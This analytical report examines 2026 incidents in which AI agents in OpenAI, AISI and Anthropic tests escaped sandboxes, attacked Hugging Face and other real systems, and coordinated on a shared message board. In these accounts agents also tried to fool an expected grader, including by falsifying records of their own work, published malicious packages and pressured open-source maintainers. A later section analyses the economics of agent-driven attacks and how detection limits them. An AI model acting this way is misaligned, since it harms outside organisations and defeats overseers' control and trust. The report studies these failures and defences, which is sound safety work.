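An agent can turn to forbidden actions as its permitted options run out, without any change in its goal. In the earlier example of a task that might be unsolvable, the next attempt had a 4% chance of success at the start. Suppose the agent also knows of a forbidden route with a constant 2% chance. After 35 failures, the permitted route's chance has dropped below 2%, so the forbidden route now looks better. An agent that considers only the chance of success will then switch, but one that rules out forbidden actions, or gives enough weight to avoiding them, will not.

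OpenAI describes a real case in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. On May 8, 2026, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it couldn't open them. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning about the problem for a long time, the agent tried to get online by attacking an internal server that supplied software packages, one of the few services it could reach. The attack failed but left a file on the server.

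Four days later, an agent on a similar task was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that agents elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the server asking them to upload it. Other agents found notes like this from May 13 and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, partly by using information from the board.

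No single agent took all these steps. But the notes stayed on the server, so later agents could build on what earlier ones had learned.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a flag. Many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough control. The benchmark's creators estimate that this affects 30 to 40% of the targets. OpenAI turned off its usual cyber safeguards and ran the tasks in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

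Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the transcripts were so long that the researchers had to use AI agents to analyze them, and they found that these agents were often unreliable. Many of the researchers' counts are therefore estimates.

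Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and others ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI calls it a "highly-persistent internal model" and had trained it to persist and to collaborate with other agents, among other abilities.

OpenAI had already received warnings. In late June, a security alert led its responders to agents that were using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, agents used the server so heavily that it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the known flaws and resumed testing on July 7, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood the significance of the agents' messages.

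On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the rebuilt server to ask other agents for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% of them had taken part.

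Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out the correct flags for their tasks without using the specified flaws. According to METR, they could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent the next several days looking for ways to get past the check they expected, including ways to falsify the records of their own work.

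The agents attacked Hugging Face largely hoping to learn how the grader worked. They used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed on the internet, and gained control of parts of the company's production systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on July 13. OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' involvement a week later.

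OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. METR had an AI agent classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the grader and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not check these classifications closely, and the two motives often overlapped. In either case, the agents were trying to get a passing score by means the task did not allow.

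Many of these agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible as set and were now trying to get a passing score anyway. Overestimating their chances at the assigned work therefore does not explain why they continued.

Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person or reporting the activity outside the group, and no agent did either.

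### OpenAI's argument about persistence

In a section titled "Persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment," OpenAI argues that models must be able to work for long periods to solve complex tasks, but that this ability contributed to the incident. Its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and as they kept trying, they often turned to out-of-bounds methods. OpenAI cites the difficulty of the tasks and the length of the runs as evidence.

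No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, despite many attempts. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The 47-fold difference is too large to be chance, but repeated failure and longer runs could both have contributed to it. Success ends a run, so agents with unsolvable tasks also had more time to find the board.

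OpenAI also gave agents different reasoning-token limits, some far higher than its products offer. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and eventually join the message board. This is the closest the evidence from these incidents comes to a comparison with a lower budget.

It doesn't show that agents become more willing to break rules as a run goes on. An agent with a constant 0.1% chance of going out of bounds on each turn has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 100 turns, and a 63% chance in 1,000. In July, the board also became much busier over time, so agents still running on July 11 had more to find. To separate inclination from opportunity, researchers would need to measure how many of the agents that had not yet gone out of bounds did so in each successive stretch of turns. OpenAI does not report this.

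Both explanations imply that a lower cap reduces the risk of an agent going outside its task in any one run. If the chance per turn is constant, ten runs of 100 turns carry about as much total risk as one run of 1,000, but if the chance rises with repeated failure, the ten short runs are safer.

OpenAI withheld the exact budgets as intellectual property, so outsiders can't convert its finding into a cap on turns or tokens. METR says the budgets varied, many agents ran for several days, and most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens.

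The budget for each run also didn't limit the group's effort, because agents could hand their work on to others. The agent that started the July message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, which then coordinated the work of hundreds of others. Agents with little budget left were recruited for experiments that could ruin their own runs, because they had less to lose. When such a run ended, the other agents kept what it had learned.

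### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

Later that month, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated networks. AISI had allowed internet access so the agents could download tools, and had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between July 25 and 28.

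| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

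AISI names persistence as one cause, as the task was hard and the agent kept looking for a way to solve it. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But other agents behaved the same way even when they had the information they needed to solve the task as intended, so the task did not have to seem impossible for this to happen. AISI's summary does not break down the ten runs by prompt, so it is unclear whether the mistake made unsanctioned actions more common.

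The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. The 21% figure may therefore overstate how often such behavior starts without outside influence.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions in AISI's test, but leaves the explanation to a later analysis. More generally, Anthropic says cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce such behavior because they favor models that persist and find creative ways around obstacles, and because evaluators run these tests many thousands of times, so even rare behavior is likely to appear.

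AISI's summary gives no token or time limit for these runs and no results for shorter ones. The incident shows that this behavior is possible, but not how much a lower cap would have reduced it. Knowing when the first unsanctioned action occurred in each of the ten runs would at least show which runs a given cap would have ended before that action.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents of its own, separate from the AISI case. They involved four models and seven runs, and in each run a single agent worked on a capture-the-flag task for about 10 to 34 hours. The prompts said that the agents had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

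In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The agent then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database. The repository's operators removed the package within an hour.

Persistence mattered mainly in carrying out the plan. The agent reached the real internet at action 30 and settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69, so a long series of failures had not driven it to the idea. The plan may even have been close to what the task's designers intended, except that they meant it to stay inside a simulation. Carrying it out took more than 1,300 further actions, mostly because the agent had trouble registering an account. It published the package around action 1,400 and kept going until its session timed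 out after action 1,881.

A cap of 100 actions would have stopped the attack but come too late to prevent the plan. A cap of 1,000 would have done the same, provided the agent had not worked faster because of it. From many such runs, but not from one, a curve like the success curves described earlier could show how much harm any smaller budget would have prevented.

The incident with an internal research model fits the pattern of a blocked task more closely. The environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, which made the task impossible, but no matching limit ended the agent's run. After discovering the shutdown at action 486, the agent searched for its target on the internet, decided that the internet was a replica built for the exercise, and broke into unrelated systems between actions 772 and 1,028.

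This agent stopped at action 1,238, when it recognized the name of a real company. Anthropic reran the transcript from that point many times, and the agent stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. If agents had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, 57% would still be going after another 100 actions. Anthropic notes that the decisions may not be independent, in which case an agent that doesn't stop early might continue indefinitely.

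The other two incidents involved older models. In four runs of the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Adding clues that the attack was unauthorized made the model much less likely to proceed, so the main problem was that it wrongly assumed it had permission and didn't check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has analyzed that incident only briefly.

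### Comparing the explanations

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the task solvable as intended? | Often not | Yes, but some prompts suggested otherwise | Not after the target shut down, in one incident |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents broke through | Allowed on purpose | Left open by mistake |
| Length of runs | Many lasted days; limits not public | Not given in AISI's summary | About 10 to 34 hours |
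| Contact between agents | About 1,200 agents | Some reused what earlier agents had left | None |
| Extent | About 700 agents joined the attack | 10 of 122 runs | 7 runs |

Faulty isolation let agents reach outsiders, but it does not explain why they tried. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been sealed as intended. But OpenAI's agents searched for a way out of an environment that was supposed to be closed, and found flaws that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

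#### Belief in a simulation

A mistaken belief that the environment was simulated is at most a partial explanation for the agents' behavior. Anthropic initially accepted this explanation because the agents kept writing that the internet was simulated, but later concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in a way that let them continue. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the run in isolation, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions.

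Anthropic then reran the transcript from the point where the agent was about to commit to its plan. When signs that the internet was real were added, the share of reruns in which the agent said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The agent still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. Telling it explicitly that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

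The agent's answers also changed during the run. Soon after it chose its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to around 15% by action 250 and close to zero after the first compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. The compaction summaries may have affected how firmly the agent held to its justification, but a single transcript isn't enough to establish that.

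In OpenAI's case, the agents often stated that Hugging Face was outside their task, so a mistake about scope can't explain the attack.

#### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward in training without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI found many cases in the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. In one, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but could not set it through the interface. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine, changed the time directly and received a reward for doing so.

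Such behavior became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. OpenAI had also trained the model during the weeks when agents were using the first message board and reaching the internet through the package server. Earlier evidence that incentives cause over-persistence was mostly indirect. This evidence is more direct, because the model encountered blocked tasks in training and was sometimes rewarded for finding a forbidden way around them.

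#### Influence between agents

Contact between agents made the Hugging Face attack much larger. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined. METR also thinks the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even in a very long run.

Most agents also had reasons of their own. Among the 100 that METR classified, 97 showed interest in the grader, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping the others. Contact between agents sometimes restrained them, too. When one asked whether it should email a researcher for access to a dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Anthropic's incidents show that an agent can also go far outside its task when working alone.

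#### Persistence

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on the highly persistent model. This doesn't prove that persistence training was the cause, because the share depends on how many agents ran on each model overall, and OpenAI had also trained this model to collaborate.

Some agents also continued partly because their set-up gave them no accepted way to end the run. Anthropic reports that agents in some of its incidents tried to stop the task, and it considers the inability to abort one reason the internal research model was prone to attack real systems.

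Anthropic's experiments suggest how a long run could weaken a rule's effect on an agent. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope into the Mythos 5 transcript shortly before harmful actions. If the reminder was the last thing the agent read, the agent stopped in 90% of reruns. That fell to 55% if the agent had taken one turn since the reminder and 40% if it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. This is evidence that an agent's own activity can make it more likely to break a rule, beyond giving it more opportunities to do so. The test covered only three turns, so it doesn't show what happens to an instruction over hundreds.

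### Experiments with impossible tasks

The incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of an impossible task. ImpasseBench comes closer, since undesired requests appeared only on blocked tasks, but those requests were much milder than an attack on a company.

Anthropic reran the internal research model's transcript with an added instruction that if a failure in the environment made the task impossible, the agent could end the run without penalty by giving a valid reason. The agent quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In the original run, the same discovery led to about 750 more actions and several break-ins.

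The same instruction worked less well later in the run. When reruns started from the point where the agent was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of them. By then it had found another possible way to continue. Both results come from a single transcript, but they suggest that an exit is most useful right after the agent discovers the task is blocked.

Anthropic also built a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of its attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. All three faced the same task, so the rate depends heavily on the model. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

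A training experiment supports the idea that reward hacking contributes to this behavior. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulated security tests, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack both internal and outside systems. It had not misbehaved as much before this training. Because the training was the only deliberate change, this is stronger evidence of a cause than a review of past runs, although another language model generated all the tool results.

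In preliminary tests, OpenAI ran the same ExploitGym tasks with the harness and system prompt from its products, and found that this could reduce a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. The product prompts include instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Such attacks are therefore not inevitable, even on a benchmark with many impossible tasks.

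None of these experiments varied the budget. To learn what extra turns contribute, researchers could give the same agents solvable and unsolvable versions of a task in a properly isolated environment. They could vary the length of the budget and whether agents have an accepted way to quit. If unauthorized actions per turn rose late in the unsolvable runs but not in equally long solvable ones, repeated failure would be the likely cause. If the rate stayed constant in both, longer runs would contain more unauthorized actions only because they gave agents more opportunities.

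## Judging the misuse risk of long-running attack agents

Nobody told the agents in the incidents of summer 2026 to attack real organizations, but a criminal or government that wants an attack does give that instruction, and an agent that keeps trying is then doing what its user wants. Computing costs are no longer much of an obstacle. Researchers have had agents write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, for about $30 to $1,000 each. British officials have seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The main remaining obstacle is the target's defenders, who may notice a long attack, lock accounts or fix the flaw before the agent can use it.

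### What persistence changes for an attacker

A persistent agent needs less supervision than one that stops after its first failed exploit and relies on a skilled person to tell it what to try next. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a case described by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker named a healthcare organization in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without saying which services to test or how to look for them. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that gave it access to a database.

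Somebody still has to build the harness for a long-running attack agent. Anthropic analyzed how people misuse its models and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now distinguishes high-risk actors from low-risk ones. Orchestration is also getting easier, because attackers can use harnesses that other people wrote for legitimate security testing.

Persistence also lets an agent try more ways into a target. Suppose a target has 50 possible weak points, each with an independent 2% chance of being exploitable. An attacker who tests five of them has about a 10% chance of finding a way in, and one who tests all 50 has about a 64% chance. A person might find the last 45 too tedious to check. An agent gains this advantage only if its attempts really differ, and agents often repeat a failed idea with small changes.

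The third change is that money can replace some expertise, which raises the question of how much money an attack takes.

### Cost per success

The price of one successful run understates what an attack costs, because the attacker also pays for the failed runs. Irregular therefore proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. If ten runs cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50.

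AISI paid an average of $10 per run of up to 50 million tokens. At that price, a task that an agent solves once in 20 attempts costs $200 per success. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few of the hardest.

Cost per success depends on the budget for each attempt. It equals *C*(*b*)/*S*(*b*), where *C*(*b*) is the average cost of an attempt with budget *b* and *S*(*b*) is the share of attempts that succeed. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so cost per success is high. As the budget grows, cost per success falls at first because more attempts succeed, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs where the agent has made a fatal mistake or can't solve the task. AISI and Irregular both found this U-shaped curve on their difficult tasks.

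In the following made-up example, an attacker makes 100 attempts at a hard task and pays $1 per million tokens, a little more than AISI's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. An attempt ends when it succeeds and otherwise uses its whole budget. When the budget is raised, the additional successes come, on average, halfway between the previous budget and the new one.

| Budget per attempt, tokens | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost per additional success |
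|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | $199 | $199 | – |
| 5 million | 10 | $483 | $48 | $32 |
| 10 million | 25 | $895 | $36 | $28 |
| 20 million | 35 | $1,595 | $46 | $70 |
| 50 million | 40 | $3,470 | $87 | $375 |

Raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens produces 15 more successes but more than doubles the cost per success. The 60 attempts that still fail account for $3,000 of the $3,470 spent. In general, the cost per success rises when an additional success costs more than the current average.

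An attacker who has thousands of similar targets, or who can start again on the same one, gets the most successes for the money by using 10 million tokens per attempt. With only one chance at a valuable target, an attacker may prefer to pay for 50 million tokens, because that raises the chance of success from 25% to 40%.

AISI suggests that evaluators look for the bottom of the curve to estimate capability without overspending. This works well for finding the lowest price of an attack, but not for finding out what a well-funded attacker could do. In the example, an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would miss 15 of the 40 successes.

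The measure also leaves out some of an attacker's expenses, such as building the harness and renting servers, and does not account for the risk of getting caught.

### Whether tokens can replace hackers

The security researcher Sean Heelan makes the strongest claim about money replacing expertise. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), he argues that people should start assuming that the number of tokens a group can use over time will soon limit its attacks more than the number of hackers it employs.

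Heelan based this on an experiment with agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave them a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and asked for working exploits in six scenarios with different goals and protections. His own agent had found the flaw, so no public exploit existed for the models to copy. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, at about $30 per run with Opus 4.5.

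The agents produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, most of them in under an hour. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 50 million tokens and just over three hours. That run cost about $50, but Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost of that success nearer $150.

According to Heelan, an attacker can get more results by using more tokens if an agent can search for a solution without human help and can check its solutions quickly and accurately. Exploit development meets both conditions, since the agent can check an exploit by seeing whether it performs the forbidden action. The work also takes place on the attacker's own computer, where a failed attempt only uses up tokens.

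Heelan notes that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript programs in Chrome and Firefox, and that he wanted to see how agents would do on those programs. Researchers at Epoch AI have since tried real browsers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to study security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model could build an attack that read files on a user's computer when the user merely opened a web page.

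The attack worked on all six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26, 2026, according to a Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Each exploit took the model 12 to 48 hours. The model used the published fixes to help find some of the flaws, but it also had to rediscover an unpublished flaw to get past the browser's sandbox.

The same approach failed on Chrome after the researchers had spent about $100,000, roughly a hundred times the cost of one Firefox exploit. A more capable model may succeed, but this one had reached a point where spending more on tokens didn't help, like the models that stalled partway through AISI's simulated networks.

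Heelan's claim is also weaker for attacks inside someone else's network, where an agent can't try everything in private first and one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the operation. He says his experiment provides less information about such attacks. He suggests watching whether companies successfully sell agents that run other firms' production systems, because that work also involves irreversible mistakes. The newest models' success on AISI's hardest range doesn't settle whether agents can carry out these attacks, since no security team was watching the network.

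Token throughput is therefore a good guide to how many exploits a group can develop once its model is capable enough for the target. The same claim about break-ins to well-defended networks is still a forecast.

### How consistently the same attack works

An attacker also needs to know whether an attack that worked once will work again. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four older models attack the same machine 100 times each. The machine had three deliberately vulnerable services: a web shop, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that anyone could enter. Each run could last at most 25 turns.

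| Model | Exploited all three services | Exploited at least one | Most common reason for an incomplete run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 92 | Stopped at the reconnaissance stage (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 69 | Provider's servers were overloaded (39 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 100 | Reached the 25-turn cap (23 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 79 | Declared the job finished too early (52 runs) |

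Sonnet 4's success rates are misleading on their own because server overload interrupted all 39 of its incomplete runs. An earlier draft of the study counted these server errors as safety refusals. Erdem corrected this after checking the full logs and finding no refusal that persisted after a single reply saying the test was authorized.

A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can retry. Qwen2.5-Coder exploited all three services in a quarter of its runs. If runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds against all three is about 76% in five runs and about 94% in ten. Erdem ran this model locally, so no provider could cut off access. The model exploited at least one service in 79 of the 100 runs, which is enough for an attacker who needs only one way in.

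Changes to the harness could probably have raised some of these rates. More than half of Qwen's runs ended because it wrongly declared success, and a program that checked the claim could have made it continue. A higher cap might have helped GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 24 turns. The harness already enforced some persistence by prompting a model to move on when the model repeated itself or stayed too long in one phase of the attack.

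Erdem also counted the different sequences of attack phases each model produced. GPT-4o-mini produced 98 in 100 runs and Gemini 48, so a defender can't rely on seeing the same sequence twice. The network traffic may have varied less, since the prompt told every model which standard tools to use.

These results come from one easy, unchanging target with no active defense, and the prompt listed the phases of the attack in order. The models also kept different amounts of their earlier conversation, and Sonnet 4 ran with a setting that makes output more random. The ranking of the models is therefore less reliable than the evidence that outcomes vary from run to run.

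### Falling prices and downloadable models

The price of a given level of attack capability has fallen quickly, largely because of open-weight models. AISI compared pairs of models with similar results, using only tasks that both models solved on every attempt. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. In another pair, the cost fell about 45-fold, from $12.50 for Opus 4.5 to $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later.

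These tasks were easy for the models, so the savings may not carry over to difficult attacks. AISI also used advertised prices, which may differ from the cost of running a downloaded model. Even so, a price difference of that size changes which attacks are worthwhile, because an attacker who would not spend $12.50 attacking a small business might spend 28 cents.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks roughly agree. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months as of October for the newer GLM-5.3. The tests differ, so the October figure doesn't mean the gap has widened.

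A large-budget test of a closed model therefore also gives early warning of what anyone may soon be able to download. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, one could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026.

### Evidence from real attacks

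Until recently, official warnings went beyond the evidence. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote on September 22 that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, again reported that experts had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws found.

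Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The change may have taken time to show up in victims' reports. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, three NCSC officials attribute the incidents to "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses that security professionals developed to test their own defenses. The most prominent is Artex. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that attackers reportedly used Artex to compromise the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned of its use by criminals and state-sponsored groups.

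The NCSC says these frameworks work faster than unaided human attackers, search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run at scale. They often test all of a target's internet-connected systems in quick succession. Effects on victims have ranged from service outages to compromised systems.

Attackers often use cheap open-weight models or buy illegally resold access to closed ones. Johnson reports that CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to agents. Many use older models, and Loui says the safeguards on these are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again.

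None of the weaknesses in the NCSC's account were new, and the agents' tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't have had before. But an agent can now find a forgotten access key in minutes, when it might previously have gone unnoticed for years. According to the NCSC, standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The risk has therefore increased most for organizations that relied on attackers not bothering to look for such weaknesses.

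Neither Martin nor Johnson gives a count of incidents, so the size of the rise is unclear. They also don't separate the effect of persistence from the effects of speed and price. An attacker who scans a thousand companies for an hour each may use the same framework as one who spends a thousand hours on a single company, but the two attacks require very different defenses.

### What limits a long attack

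Most tests leave out the obstacles that make a long attack difficult. The ranges in which AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview were undefended and did not penalize actions that would trigger an alert. A real login system may lock an account after a few wrong passwords, so an agent with enough tokens for a million guesses may get only five. The cost per success in a range is best read as a lower bound on the cost of attacking a defended target with the same flaws.

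Targets also change during an attack. After Epoch AI reported the hole in Firefox's sandbox, Mozilla closed it in the version released on October 27. An exploit that takes 48 hours to develop is useless against users who install the fix within a day. When two models solved AISI's hardest range, the NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet and apply fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

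#### Providers

A company that runs a closed model can monitor its use, block requests and suspend users. A long attack gives the company more chances to step in, because every turn passes through its servers. Anthropic says it updated its detection systems after studying real misuse. But a suspended user can switch to an illegal reseller or a downloaded model. AISI points out that once developers publish a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to monitor and ban its users.

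An open-weight model's built-in refusals offer limited protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also found that the earlier GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits despite its safeguards.

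#### Detection

Long activity on a target's systems is easier to notice. If each action has an independent probability *p* of detection, the chance that *n* actions all go unnoticed is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each action has a 0.1% chance of being detected, an attack of 100 actions goes undetected about 90% of the time. An attack of 2,000 actions, slightly more than Claude Mythos 5 took in its longest reported incident, goes undetected only about 13.5% of the time. If every attack takes 2,000 actions and detection always stops the attack, the attacker's cost per success is about 7.4 times as high as it would be without detection.

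A 13.5% chance of going undetected may deter an attacker who has one important target and can't risk discovery. It is less likely to deter a criminal who attacks 1,000 companies and doesn't mind being noticed by most of them, since about 135 attacks would go undetected.

In practice, the chance of detecting an action depends on the target and on the agent's earlier actions. One failed login looks harmless, but 500 in an hour form a pattern, so the risk per action may rise during a run. Some targets have nobody watching. If 30% of targets are unwatched and the rest have a 0.1% chance of detecting each action, about 39% of attacks of 2,000 actions go undetected. That is almost three times as many as in the simple calculation, which treats the chance as constant and independent.

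The NCSC says today's frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. If the chance of detecting each action fell to 0.01%, an attack of 2,000 actions would go unnoticed 82% of the time. Defenders also have to respond to a detection before the damage is done. In the Argentine case, they would have had at most 90 minutes before the agent exploited the flaw.

Only actions that reach the target count toward *n*. Epoch AI's agent could work on a Firefox exploit for two days without sending anything to a victim, and the finished attack needed only one visit to a web page. A large budget adds most to the danger when the agent can use it without contacting the target's systems, so evaluators should record how much of a long run has to take place on those systems.

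### What defenders gain

Defenders can run the same agents on their own software, usually with full access to the source code and no risk of being locked out. They can let an agent search for days and fix the real flaws it finds before an attacker uses them. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

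Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody has fixed it and users have installed the fix. In November, the head of the NCSC said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month. *When AI leaves the lab*, a report on a UK government pilot of frontier models for defense, describes the remaining difficulty as combining prioritization, review and the writing of fixes without overwhelming the people involved. Giving agents more tokens can make this worse if they report flaws faster than people can check them.

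Agents can also write fixes, but they are not always as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested three agent systems on both tasks, using 209 publicly known memory flaws. A system using GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, and one using Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. A system using GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it exploited, 175 against 161, but that difference could be due to chance.

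Heldt's team also used five software environments whose flaws had no public solutions. Each agent had three hours per task. On average, agents scored higher on repair in two environments and on attack in the other three, so whether they are better at repair or attack depends on the software. In separate tests of cryptographic weaknesses, they did better at repair.

It is harder to tell when a repair is finished than when an attack is. An attack is finished when the exploit works, but a repair can stop one exploit and leave another route open. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 test intervals in which a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, and another exploit still succeeded in 92 of them, or about 18%. This isn't the failure rate of finished repairs, because some of the intervals came from unfinished work and many came from the same sessions.

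A defender can make the signal more reliable by running a persistent attack agent against each proposed fix and accepting the fix only if the agent fails after using a large budget. Someone also has to test that the software still works. Even then, an attacker with a better model or a larger budget might find another way in.

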